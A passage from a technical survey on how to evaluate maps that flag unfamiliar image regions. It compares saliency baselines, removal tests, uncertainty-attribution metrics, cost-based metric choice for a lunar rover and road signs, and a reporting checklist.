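A method should flag almost nothing in an entirely familiar picture unless the cut-off forces it to. Pohland and Tomlin report no separate score for such pictures. Among the sign images, the most useful familiar pictures would be the 30 km/h signs. If a map marks the 3 on these as strongly as the 2 on a 20 km/h sign, the method is detecting the left-hand digit rather than the unfamiliar one.

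An ordinary significance test on the flagged region is misleading because the map has already selected the most extreme region. Suppose an empty lunar picture has 20 segments that differ only by independent noise, and the evaluator tests whether the highest-scoring one is unusual. A test that treats this segment as chosen in advance will give a p-value below 0.05 in 64 per cent of such pictures (1 − 0.95²⁰).

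Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023) address this for prediction saliency maps in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*. They treat the salient region as a hypothesis selected by the network and calculate the p-value conditional on that selection. In the example, this means comparing the top segment only with noise pictures in which the same segment also ranks first. False findings then occur at the intended rate of 5 per cent. The calculation requires a statistical model of the noise. A low p-value shows only that a region differs from a reference by more than noise would explain, so a bright but familiar rock could pass the test.

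### Ten prediction saliency methods

As their own control, Pohland and Tomlin scored ten prediction saliency methods as if they were unfamiliarity maps. These methods use the model but explain its predictions, so they test whether a map needs to measure unfamiliarity to match the masks. The table gives the likelihood ratios, where 1 means a flag carries no information. The paper has no accuracy figures for Score-CAM on the signs.

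| TPR/FPR (our arithmetic) | Lunar | Signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Score-CAM | 1.2 | – | 0.4 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| LayerCAM | 1.1 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

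On the lunar pictures, all ten methods score below 2, while the five proposed methods score between 2.6 and 76. Overall accuracy would not have shown this difference, because six of the ten have a higher accuracy than image cropping. The best of the ten is Guided Grad-CAM, which failed the weight randomization test. Its small advantage may come from the sharp outlines of astronauts and structures. Running an edge detector on the same pictures could confirm this.

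The signs give a different result:

| Speed-limit signs | Overall accuracy | TPR | TNR | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 87.59% | 54.00% | 88.78% | 14.09% | 98.21% |
| Eigen-CAM | 71.66% | 62.17% | 71.99% | 6.78% | 98.27% |
| Competency gradients | 83.98% | 60.99% | 84.85% | 12.76% | 98.41% |
| Reconstruction loss | 92.19% | 58.14% | 93.43% | 26.20% | 98.44% |

LayerCAM has higher accuracy and PPV than competency gradients, but finds less of the digit. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for the gradients, at 72.9 per cent against 71.4, so the published rates don't show which map is better. Eigen-CAM has a higher TPR than all five proposed methods, but only because it flags 28 per cent of the familiar pixels. If competency gradients or reconstruction loss added random flags until they reached the same FPR, their TPRs would rise to about 67 or 68 per cent.

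The lunar and park results support Pohland and Tomlin's view that prediction saliency methods aren't suited to this task, but the sign results don't support such a general conclusion. LayerCAM may just be marking the digit that the classifier has to read, but the same doubt then applies to competency gradients, which score no better overall on the signs. Only reconstruction loss beats LayerCAM on all five measures.

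In the park, nine of the ten have ratios below 1, so their flags are evidence of familiarity. This makes sense if the classifier bases its prediction on the familiar forest and grass. It also suggests reversing the flags as another control. Reversed Eigen-CAM would have an overall accuracy of 72.8 per cent (our arithmetic), less than 3 points below reconstruction loss, and a TPR of 83.2 per cent, higher than either leading method. Its TNR would be only 52.3 per cent, so both leading methods remain clearly ahead on balanced accuracy. Still, part of the leading methods' success in the park could come from marking whatever the classifier doesn't use.

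### Explanations of OOD inputs

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* gives another reason to doubt prediction saliency maps. In some settings, a model's maps for OOD inputs looked much like the maps for the same inputs from a model trained on that kind of data, so someone looking at them could not tell that the inputs were unfamiliar to the first model. Adebayo and colleagues also gave 54 people saliency maps and asked them to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready to sell. The participants relied mainly on the classifier's predictions rather than the maps.

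Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, cite this result as a reason to explain OOD detectors differently. Their explanations use concepts, which are directions in the classifier's features, such as one for "dolphin-like skin". To check whether a set of concepts is sufficient, they rebuild the features from the concept scores alone and run the detector on the rebuilt features. Detection completeness compares the two AUROCs, after subtracting the 0.5 that guessing would give:

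Detection completeness = (AUROC with rebuilt features − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

If AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.82, completeness is 0.32/0.40, or 80 per cent. Completeness compares the explanation with the detector's performance and needs no labelled regions, although the evaluator must know which pictures are OOD. Two detectors can have the same AUROC but disagree about individual pictures, so high completeness doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain each decision.

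### Removing or blurring the highest-scoring pixels

An evaluator can also test a map without a mask by changing the pixels it marks. If those pixels cause the model's uncertainty, removing them should reduce it. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the map and the model's uncertainty for a picture.
2. Rank the pixels by their values on the map.
3. Replace the top 5 per cent with a filler, such as blur or the average colour, and compute the uncertainty again.
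4. Repeat with the next 5 per cent, and plot the uncertainty against the share of pixels removed.
5. Average the area under the curve over all pictures. A smaller area means that uncertainty fell sooner.

The main objection is that the altered pictures are also unfamiliar to the model. A grey patch on the moon is no more like the training data than an astronaut is, so covering the astronaut may leave the uncertainty unchanged, and a correct map would fail. A poor map could pass if the filler happens to resemble something familiar, as blur may resemble smooth soil.

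The test is also circular for pixel perturbation, which makes its map by covering segments. Covering the same segments with the same filler repeats that calculation, so the evaluator should at least use a different filler.

A control curve makes the result easier to interpret. Suppose uncertainty starts at 0.80, rises to 0.85 when the evaluator removes the 5 per cent of pixels that the map ranks highest, and rises to 0.95 when the evaluator instead removes randomly placed patches of the same size and shape. Removing the marked pixels leaves uncertainty 0.10 lower than removing the random patches, which supports the map even though the first result alone suggests that it failed. This comparison assumes that the filler does equal damage everywhere, which may not be true near the edge of an object, so the evaluator should repeat the test with several fillers.

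### Eight metrics for uncertainty maps

Schiller and colleagues used eight metrics to compare removal with other label-free tests. Their data were MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a wine-quality dataset with 11 measurements per wine. To estimate uncertainty, they ran each network many times with different parts randomly switched off. They took the variance of the predictions as the uncertainty, and the variance of each feature's attribution across runs as that feature's contribution to it.

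| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Feature flipping | Whether uncertainty falls after removing the highest-ranked features |
| Repeatability (two versions) | Whether repeated runs give similar attributions |
| Relative input stability | Whether similar inputs have similar attributions |
| Complexity | How widely the attribution is spread over the features |
| Relative rank improvement | Whether a feature rises in rank after the evaluator makes it abnormal |
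| Uncertainty conveyance similarity (two versions) | Whether the attributions match a mathematical approximation of how uncertainty spreads through the network |

The last two rows measure conveyance, a property that Schiller and colleagues introduced. It describes how reliably uncertainty that the evaluator adds on purpose reaches the attributions of the features responsible. For each wine, they moved one measurement at a time to four standard deviations above its average and calculated:

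Relative rank improvement = (old rank − new rank) / old rank

A feature that moves from eighth to second place scores 0.75. On the wine data, Integrated Gradients and two similar methods averaged about 0.7, while SHAP, which samples combinations of features, averaged −0.5. LIME, which fits a simple model to random variations of the input, averaged −2.0.

The paper gives no random baseline for this metric. We calculate that, with 11 features and no ties, random ranking gives an average of −0.65, always ranking the altered feature first gives 0.73, and always ranking it last gives −2.02. The gradient-based methods are therefore almost perfect, and SHAP is close to random. LIME ranks the altered feature last nearly every time, so reversing its ranking would make it almost perfect too.

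On MNIST, Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of 25 random patches, and every method scored between −0.14 and −0.44. They consider whether poor attributions or a flaw in the metric caused these scores. If the metric ranks single pixels, random rankings of all 784 pixels would average about −2.6, so the results may be better than chance despite being negative. However, many pixels in a digit image are identical, and ties could change this baseline considerably.

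A baseline would also have helped to interpret the repeatability scores. SHAP's attributions for the same wine in different runs had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the correlation between their rankings was about 0.01. Their complexity was 2.38 out of a possible 2.40, so SHAP spread the uncertainty almost evenly over all 11 features. Any two such sets of positive values have a cosine similarity near 1, even if their rankings are random.

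The removal test gave weak evidence. With one of the two ways of switching off parts of the network, the area under the curve for the wine data was between 1.12 and 1.22. If the curve shows uncertainty relative to its starting value, these areas mean that removing the supposed causes of uncertainty increased it on average. Schiller and colleagues accept that replacing features can move an input outside the training data and create new uncertainty. The test also hardly distinguished SHAP and LIME from the other methods, although the theory behind these attributions doesn't apply to random sampling.

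Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough, partly because of low "inter-method reliability". This figure measures whether different attribution methods do well on the same inputs, not whether different metrics agree. For feature flipping it was 0.82 on the wine data and 0.04 on MNIST. The near-zero correlations between the two conveyance metrics are better evidence. SHAP also came first on relative input stability for the wine data, even though its rankings were nearly random. Schiller and colleagues interpret the low correlations as showing that the two metrics capture different aspects of conveyance. But for the gradient-based methods on the wine data, relative rank improvement is so close to its maximum that it may vary too little to show a correlation.

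### Maps of missing and conflicting evidence

Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, used removal tests on maps that separate two sources of uncertainty. Vacuity is a lack of evidence for any class, while dissonance is strong evidence for several classes at once. Their network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ for each of K classes. The belief in class k and the vacuity u are then:

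bₖ = eₖ / S and u = K / S, where S is the total evidence plus K

With ten classes and 30 units of evidence, all for one class, S is 40, the belief in that class is 0.75 and the vacuity is 0.25.

Jeong and colleagues turn vacuity into a map by computing a prediction saliency map for each class, rescaling it, multiplying it by the belief in that class, and subtracting the sum across classes from 1. In the example, a pixel with a rescaled saliency of 0.9 for the favoured class, which has a belief of 0.75, gets 1 − 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.325. A pixel that matters to no class gets 1, whether it shows an astronaut or black sky. The vacuity map is thus a reversed prediction saliency map, much like the reversed Eigen-CAM control for the park, and needs the same tests on familiar backgrounds.

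The dissonance map gives high values to pixels that matter to two or more classes with a belief above 0.1. In a picture of a cat, for which the model's beliefs were 0.35 for cat and 0.37 for dog, the map marked the face and upper body. Another picture showed a parachutist and the Statue of Liberty. The model had no class for statues and split its belief between parachute (0.47) and church (0.33), leaving a vacuity of only 0.21. The unfamiliar statue appeared mainly as conflicting evidence, so a low vacuity doesn't mean that everything in a picture is familiar.

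Jeong and colleagues tested the maps on five datasets by removing pixels in descending and ascending order of value. They expected removing high-vacuity pixels to reduce uncertainty. According to their discussion of the averages, however, uncertainty rose in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and attribution method. It rose more when they removed low-vacuity pixels first, and they take this difference as confirmation that the maps work. The difference shows that high-vacuity pixels affect the model less, but it doesn't show that they cause its uncertainty.

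The design made such a cause hard to find. For each class, the test used up to 200 correctly classified images, chosen for the model's high belief in its prediction, so there was little uncertainty to remove. On MNIST, the test replaced removed pixels with black, which is also the background color, so removing background pixels changed almost nothing. The evidence on dissonance is even more limited for two datasets, since only 5 MNIST images and 33 brain scans had any dissonance to test.

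Jeong and colleagues trained the models in these tests partly on artificial OOD images, such as noise and shuffled pixels, with labels spread evenly over all classes. This should make the models' uncertainty more reliable on altered images. But it also raises their uncertainty on unusual images, so the increase in uncertainty after removal may partly reflect the training.

### When the two kinds of test disagree

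A map may match the mask closely even though removing its highest-scoring pixels doesn't reduce the model's uncertainty. This may happen because the filler is as unfamiliar to the model as the object, or because a second astronaut keeps the uncertainty high. If comparing with random patches and trying several fillers don't change the result, the map probably finds new objects without showing why the model is uncertain. The edge, brightness and retraining controls can then show whether the map responds to the objects' novelty or only to their appearance.

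We would expect the opposite result, a poor match with the mask but a large fall in uncertainty after removal, if the model were reacting to an odd patch of background. The filler could also cause this result, especially if the method used the same filler to make the map.

A simulator allows a cleaner test because it can render the same lunar view without the astronaut, showing ordinary ground where the astronaut stood instead of a filler. Suppose the competency score is 0.20 for the original image and the map marks a patch of soil. If removing the astronaut raises the score to 0.80 but replacing the marked patch with ordinary soil leaves it at 0.20, the map disagrees with the mask and also fails to identify what lowered the score. If removing the astronaut leaves the score at 0.20 but replacing the patch raises it to 0.80, the map has correctly identified what lowered the score.

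With real photographs, the evaluator can take a second picture after the object has gone, or replace the object with realistic background. The evaluator should first test this filling on ordinary regions of familiar pictures, where the competency score should stay the same. If the score falls, the filling itself is unfamiliar to the model, and the evaluator can't use the removal test to settle the disagreement.

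## Choosing metrics for a given use and reporting them

Which score matters most depends on what happens after the map flags something. If a rover steers around every flagged area, a missed astronaut can mean a collision, while a false flag usually causes only a detour. The evaluator should therefore look first at TPR and at the share of objects the map finds. Detecting every astronaut matters more here than capturing each one's full outline.

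If a person checks the flags, PPV matters more, because it determines how much of the checking is wasted. People check patches rather than pixels, so the evaluator should also count the false patches for each real object found. With one method in Chan and colleagues' road-obstacle test, a person would dismiss about 45 false patches for every real obstacle found. TPR is still worth reporting, because someone who looks only at the flags never sees what the map fails to flag.

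A system may also clear unflagged areas without further checks, in which case its NPV must be high compared with the value that random flags would give. In the lunar worked example, 4 per cent of all pixels are unfamiliar, compared with 1.3 per cent of unflagged pixels. The cleared area includes all 120 missed astronaut pixels, so the operator also needs to know how often an entire object is cleared.

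### What a rover does with the map

*Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, also by Pohland and Tomlin, compares six planners for a simulated lunar rover. Each planner made ten runs on each of five routes, which took the rover past an astronaut in two different ways, up to a habitat, around two sets of ladders, and between them. The maps came from a version of PaRCE, so the results don't directly test the five methods in the earlier paper.

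Without any competency information, the rover collided in 70 per cent of runs. A second planner used only the competency score of the whole image, and made the rover back up and turn when the score fell below 0.8. This cut collisions to 4 per cent, but the rover ran out of time in 90 per cent of runs. Planners with regional maps either turned the rover away from nearby low-scoring regions or discarded any path that crossed one.

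The summary table in the paper doesn't match its separate tables for the five routes. The averages below are our arithmetic.

| Planner | Collisions, summary | Collisions, average of routes | Goal reached, summary | Goal reached, average of routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competency information | 70% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| Whole-image score, turns away | 4% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Regional map, turns away | 10% | 8% | 90% | 84% |
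| Regional map, discards paths | 8% | 16% | 88% | 92% |
| Both scores, turns away | 2% | 10% | 88% | 76% |
| Both scores, discards paths | 4% | 14% | 100% | 92% |

Both sets of figures support the main finding. With regional maps, the rover reached its goal far more often than with the whole-image score alone, and it collided far less often than with no competency information. The two sets differ on whether adding the maps led to more collisions than using the whole-image score alone. In the summary, the last planner has the same collision rate as the one that used only the whole-image score, but in the route tables it has seven collisions in 50 runs against two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

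The planners that discard paths use the lowest score along each path, so a single false flag is enough to rule out a safe path. If a path crosses ten familiar regions, and each has an independent 6 per cent chance of a false flag, the planner will discard 46 per cent of such paths. But it will also discard a path through an astronaut even if the map flags only part of the astronaut on that path. An evaluator can measure both effects by evaluating paths instead of pixels and reporting the share of unsafe paths that the planner accepts and the share of safe paths that it discards.

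The route between the ladders shows why the position of a flag matters. The planner that used both scores but could only turn away never reached the goal there, while the one that discarded paths succeeded in nine of ten runs. A false flag in the gap could block the only direct way through, and one in the sky would do no harm, but both count equally toward the FPR. Some collisions happened because the rover has a narrow camera view and no memory of obstacles that have left that view, so no score computed from the images would have predicted them.

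Running time can also rule out a method. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, this rover would travel 1.2 metres while image cropping computed one lunar map, but about 6 centimetres while reconstruction loss computed one.

### Expected cost per pixel

If an operator can estimate how much worse a miss is than a false flag, the evaluator can combine both kinds of error in one figure:

Expected cost = p × FNR × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × FPR × cost of a false flag

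Here p is the prevalence and FNR is the miss rate. The ranking of methods depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the cost of a false flag can be set to 1. The table applies the formula to the rates Pohland and Tomlin published for the speed-limit signs, at the estimated prevalence of 3.5 per cent.

| Per 10,000 sign pixels (our arithmetic) | Missed pixels | False flags | Cost if a miss costs 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
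|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty map | 350 | 0 | 350 | 3,500 | 17,500 | 35,000 |
| Reconstruction loss | 147 | 634 | 781 | 2,099 | 7,960 | 15,285 |
| Competency gradients | 137 | 1,462 | 1,599 | 2,827 | 8,289 | 15,115 |
| Full map | 0 | 9,650 | 9,650 | 9,650 | 9,650 | 9,650 |

Reconstruction loss gives a lower weighted error than flagging nothing once a miss counts about 3 times as much as a false flag. Above a ratio of about 62, flagging every pixel gives the lowest weighted error. Competency gradients do better than reconstruction loss only above a ratio of about 83, because they find few extra pixels of the digit and add more than 800 false flags, so they are never the best option. The other three methods miss more of the digit and make more false flags than reconstruction loss, so they do worse than it at any ratio.

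A map is worth using when the cost ratio lies between two limits set by the map's predictive values. The map beats the empty map, so its flags are worth acting on, when the ratio exceeds the number of false flags per correct flag, (1 − PPV)/PPV. It beats the full map, so the unflagged pixels can safely be left alone, when the ratio is below the number of correctly unflagged pixels per missed pixel, NPV/(1 − NPV). In the lunar worked example, these limits are 420/280, or 1.5, and 9,180/120, or 76.5.

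In the park, averaging the gradient and reconstruction maps is the best choice when a miss is between about 0.6 and 3.4 times as bad as a false flag (our calculation, at a prevalence of 65 per cent). So the case for combining them is stronger than their nearly equal balanced accuracies suggest, but only within that range.

These break-even points are rough. The figure of 83 depends on a gap of less than 3 points between two average TPRs, and a one-point change in that gap would move the figure to about 61 or 128. The calculation also treats per-image averages as if they were pooled rates. Every image in the test has an unfamiliar digit. If only one in ten did, the prevalence would be 0.35 per cent, and reconstruction loss would beat the empty map only above a ratio of about 32.

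A more basic limit is that the formula adds up pixels. It penalizes missing half a digit on each of two signs as much as missing one whole digit, although a driver might still notice the half-marked digits. For a rover, it makes more sense to multiply the number of missed objects by a penalty for a collision and the number of false patches by a penalty for a detour.

The relative losses from misses and false flags can also set the threshold. If a map gives the true probability that each pixel is unfamiliar, expected loss is lowest when a pixel is flagged if that probability exceeds 1/(1 + r), where r is the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false flag. The rover's threshold of 0.8, if we take the regional score literally, flags a region when its probability of being familiar is below 80 per cent. That minimises expected loss if entering an unfamiliar region is four times as bad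 as avoiding a familiar one, a ratio that seems low when a miss could mean hitting an astronaut.

### A test of usefulness on chest X-rays

A map is useful only if it improves a decision that the system could already make without it. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on a large scale by asking whether prediction saliency maps reveal a classifier's individual errors. They did not test unfamiliarity maps or try to locate unfamiliar regions.

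They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both at three sites: the NIH, Stanford Hospital, and a pair of hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, each on whether one X-ray showed one of up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart. When a model reported a finding, it was wrong 47 to 66 per cent of the time, depending on the model and site.

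Chapagai and colleagues summarised each map by its "anatomical enrichment", the share of the map's positive attribution that lies in the chest region divided by the region's share of the image. If the region covers 60 per cent of the image and contains 90 per cent of the attribution, enrichment is 1.5. They expected wrong findings to have lower values because the model would be relying more on pixels outside the chest region.

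They compared this measure with the model's confidence, measured mainly by how far its output was from the decision threshold. Using NIH data, they fitted one error detector to confidence alone and another to confidence and enrichment, then applied both to new decisions at all three sites. Adding enrichment changed the AUROC for separating correct from wrong decisions by between −0.023 and +0.008, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

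In Hanoi, adding enrichment made the convolutional network's error detector worse. At the NIH, findings with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often after adjusting for confidence, so the detector learned to rate such findings as more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, they were more often right. Refitting the detector with local labels raised AUROC by up to 0.052 for findings the models had missed, but gave no reliable gain for findings they reported. Chapagai and colleagues added this analysis after the planned tests and treat it as exploratory.

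A likely reason for the poor result is that confident false positives, like true positives, rest on strong apparent evidence in the chest. The study is therefore evidence against using plausible-looking maps as a safety check. It is weaker evidence against saliency maps in general, because it tested only one summary of each map and did not ask radiologists to use the maps.

The result about cut-offs applies more directly to unfamiliarity maps. With cut-offs tuned at the NIH, the convolutional network detected 42.4 per cent of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) there, but only 0.8 per cent at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford X-rays well, with an AUROC of 0.83, so the problem was the cut-off. An unfamiliarity map could fail in the same way if a new camera shifted all its scores. Its AUROC could still be good, so the evaluator should check the cut-off on images from each new site.

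### Metrics Reloaded

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) sets out a general procedure for choosing metrics in biomedical image analysis. The user first writes a "problem fingerprint", a list of the problem's properties that affect the choice. Some concern the user's priorities, such as whether borders matter or whether one kind of error is worse. Others describe the size and shape of the targets, the balance of the classes, the quality of the labels, and the kind of output the algorithm produces. The user then follows a decision tree from these properties to a set of metrics.

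The choice of metric does not depend on how the explanation method works. For example, the fact that a network was trained to maximise a particular overlap score is no reason to evaluate it with that score.

The first decision is whether the task is to classify whole images, detect objects or label pixels. The procedure addresses mistakes in this choice, along with other common mistakes that Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues collected in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023). Pohland and Tomlin's three test sets require different choices. The table shows our own application of the procedure.

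| Property | Lunar pictures | Speed-limit signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Each astronaut or structure | One digit | The area around the pavilion |
| Number per picture | May vary | One | One area, possibly in several pieces |
| Borders | Mostly clear | Clear | Doubtful in places, such as the gravel |
| Task | Detecting objects | Labelling pixels | Labelling pixels |
| Suitable scores | Share of objects found, false patches per picture | F1 or intersection over union, plus a border score | Intersection over union, plus a border score with a tolerance |

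For object detection, Maier-Hein and colleagues reject overall accuracy, TNR and AUROC because true negatives can't be counted. For example, an image of the moon with no astronauts in it has no definite number of correct non-detections. They also recommend treating a segmentation task as object detection when the targets are only a few pixels across, as a distant astronaut might be.

For labelling pixels, Metrics Reloaded recommends reporting an overlap score together with a score that compares borders. When the labels are imprecise, it suggests normalized surface distance, which measures the share of the two borders that lies within a chosen tolerance of each other. A rover that has to pass close to a structure needs the border score because two maps can have the same overlap with the correct labels while only one of them puts the edge in the right place.

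They also advise computing pixel scores for each image and then averaging, because pixels in the same image are highly correlated. This correlation is a reason to resample whole images, but it doesn't rule out a pooled PPV.

When errors have unequal costs, *Metrics Reloaded* recommends expected cost, which it describes as a generalisation of accuracy. It also includes net benefit, a score from medical prediction that puts benefits and harms on the same scale. For an unfamiliarity map:

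Net benefit = p × TPR − (1 − p) × FPR / r

If a miss on the signs is 10 times as bad as a false flag, we calculate a net benefit of 0.014 for reconstruction loss and 0.007 for competency gradients. Using reconstruction loss instead of the empty map is then as beneficial as correctly flagging 140 pixels in every 10,000 with no false flags. Flagging everything has a net benefit of −0.06, so it would do more harm than good.

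The procedure is based on agreement among a consortium of 73 experts, more than 75 per cent of whom had to approve each main component. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that no method exists for measuring whether one set of metrics is better than another, so the agreement doesn't prove that the recommended scores predict usefulness. They also left out how to handle labels on which annotators disagree, so the procedure can't be used to decide whether the gravel in the park should count as unfamiliar. It does require the evaluator to state the properties of the task before choosing a score.

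### A reporting checklist

Readers can judge and reuse a result only if they know how the evaluator produced it. The checklist has eight items, each applied to the speed-limit test.

| Item | What to report | What Pohland and Tomlin give for the signs | What they leave unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label rule | What counts as unfamiliar, and who marked it | Manual labels, with only the digit 2 unfamiliar | Number of annotators, their agreement and the rule for borders |
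| Prevalence | Share of unfamiliar pixels, in the test and in expected use | Nothing, but the rates imply about 3.5% (our arithmetic) | The actual share, and how often 20 km/h signs would appear in use |
| Cut-off | Its value and how the evaluator chose it | Nothing | Both |
| Raw counts | TP, FP, TN and FN for each picture | Only percentages | The counts and the number of test pictures |
| Baselines | Scores of simple maps on the same pictures | Ten prediction saliency methods | Scores for empty, full, random and edge maps |
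| Averaging rule | Pooled or per image, with a rule for undefined scores | Averages over all test pictures | The rule for pictures in which a map flags nothing |
| Intervals | Confidence intervals from resampled pictures | Nothing | Intervals for each method and for the differences between methods |
| Running time | Average time, processor and image size | 0.109 to 24.27 seconds per picture on a 2.3 GHz quad-core processor | Image size and variation between pictures |

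Pohland and Tomlin share their code and data, so another researcher could recover much of the missing information by rerunning the test. Publishing the four counts for each picture and method would save most of that work, because readers could use them to calculate the prevalence, the simplest baselines and the confidence intervals. The paper would still need a sentence each on the cut-off and the labelling rule, which readers can't work out from the counts.
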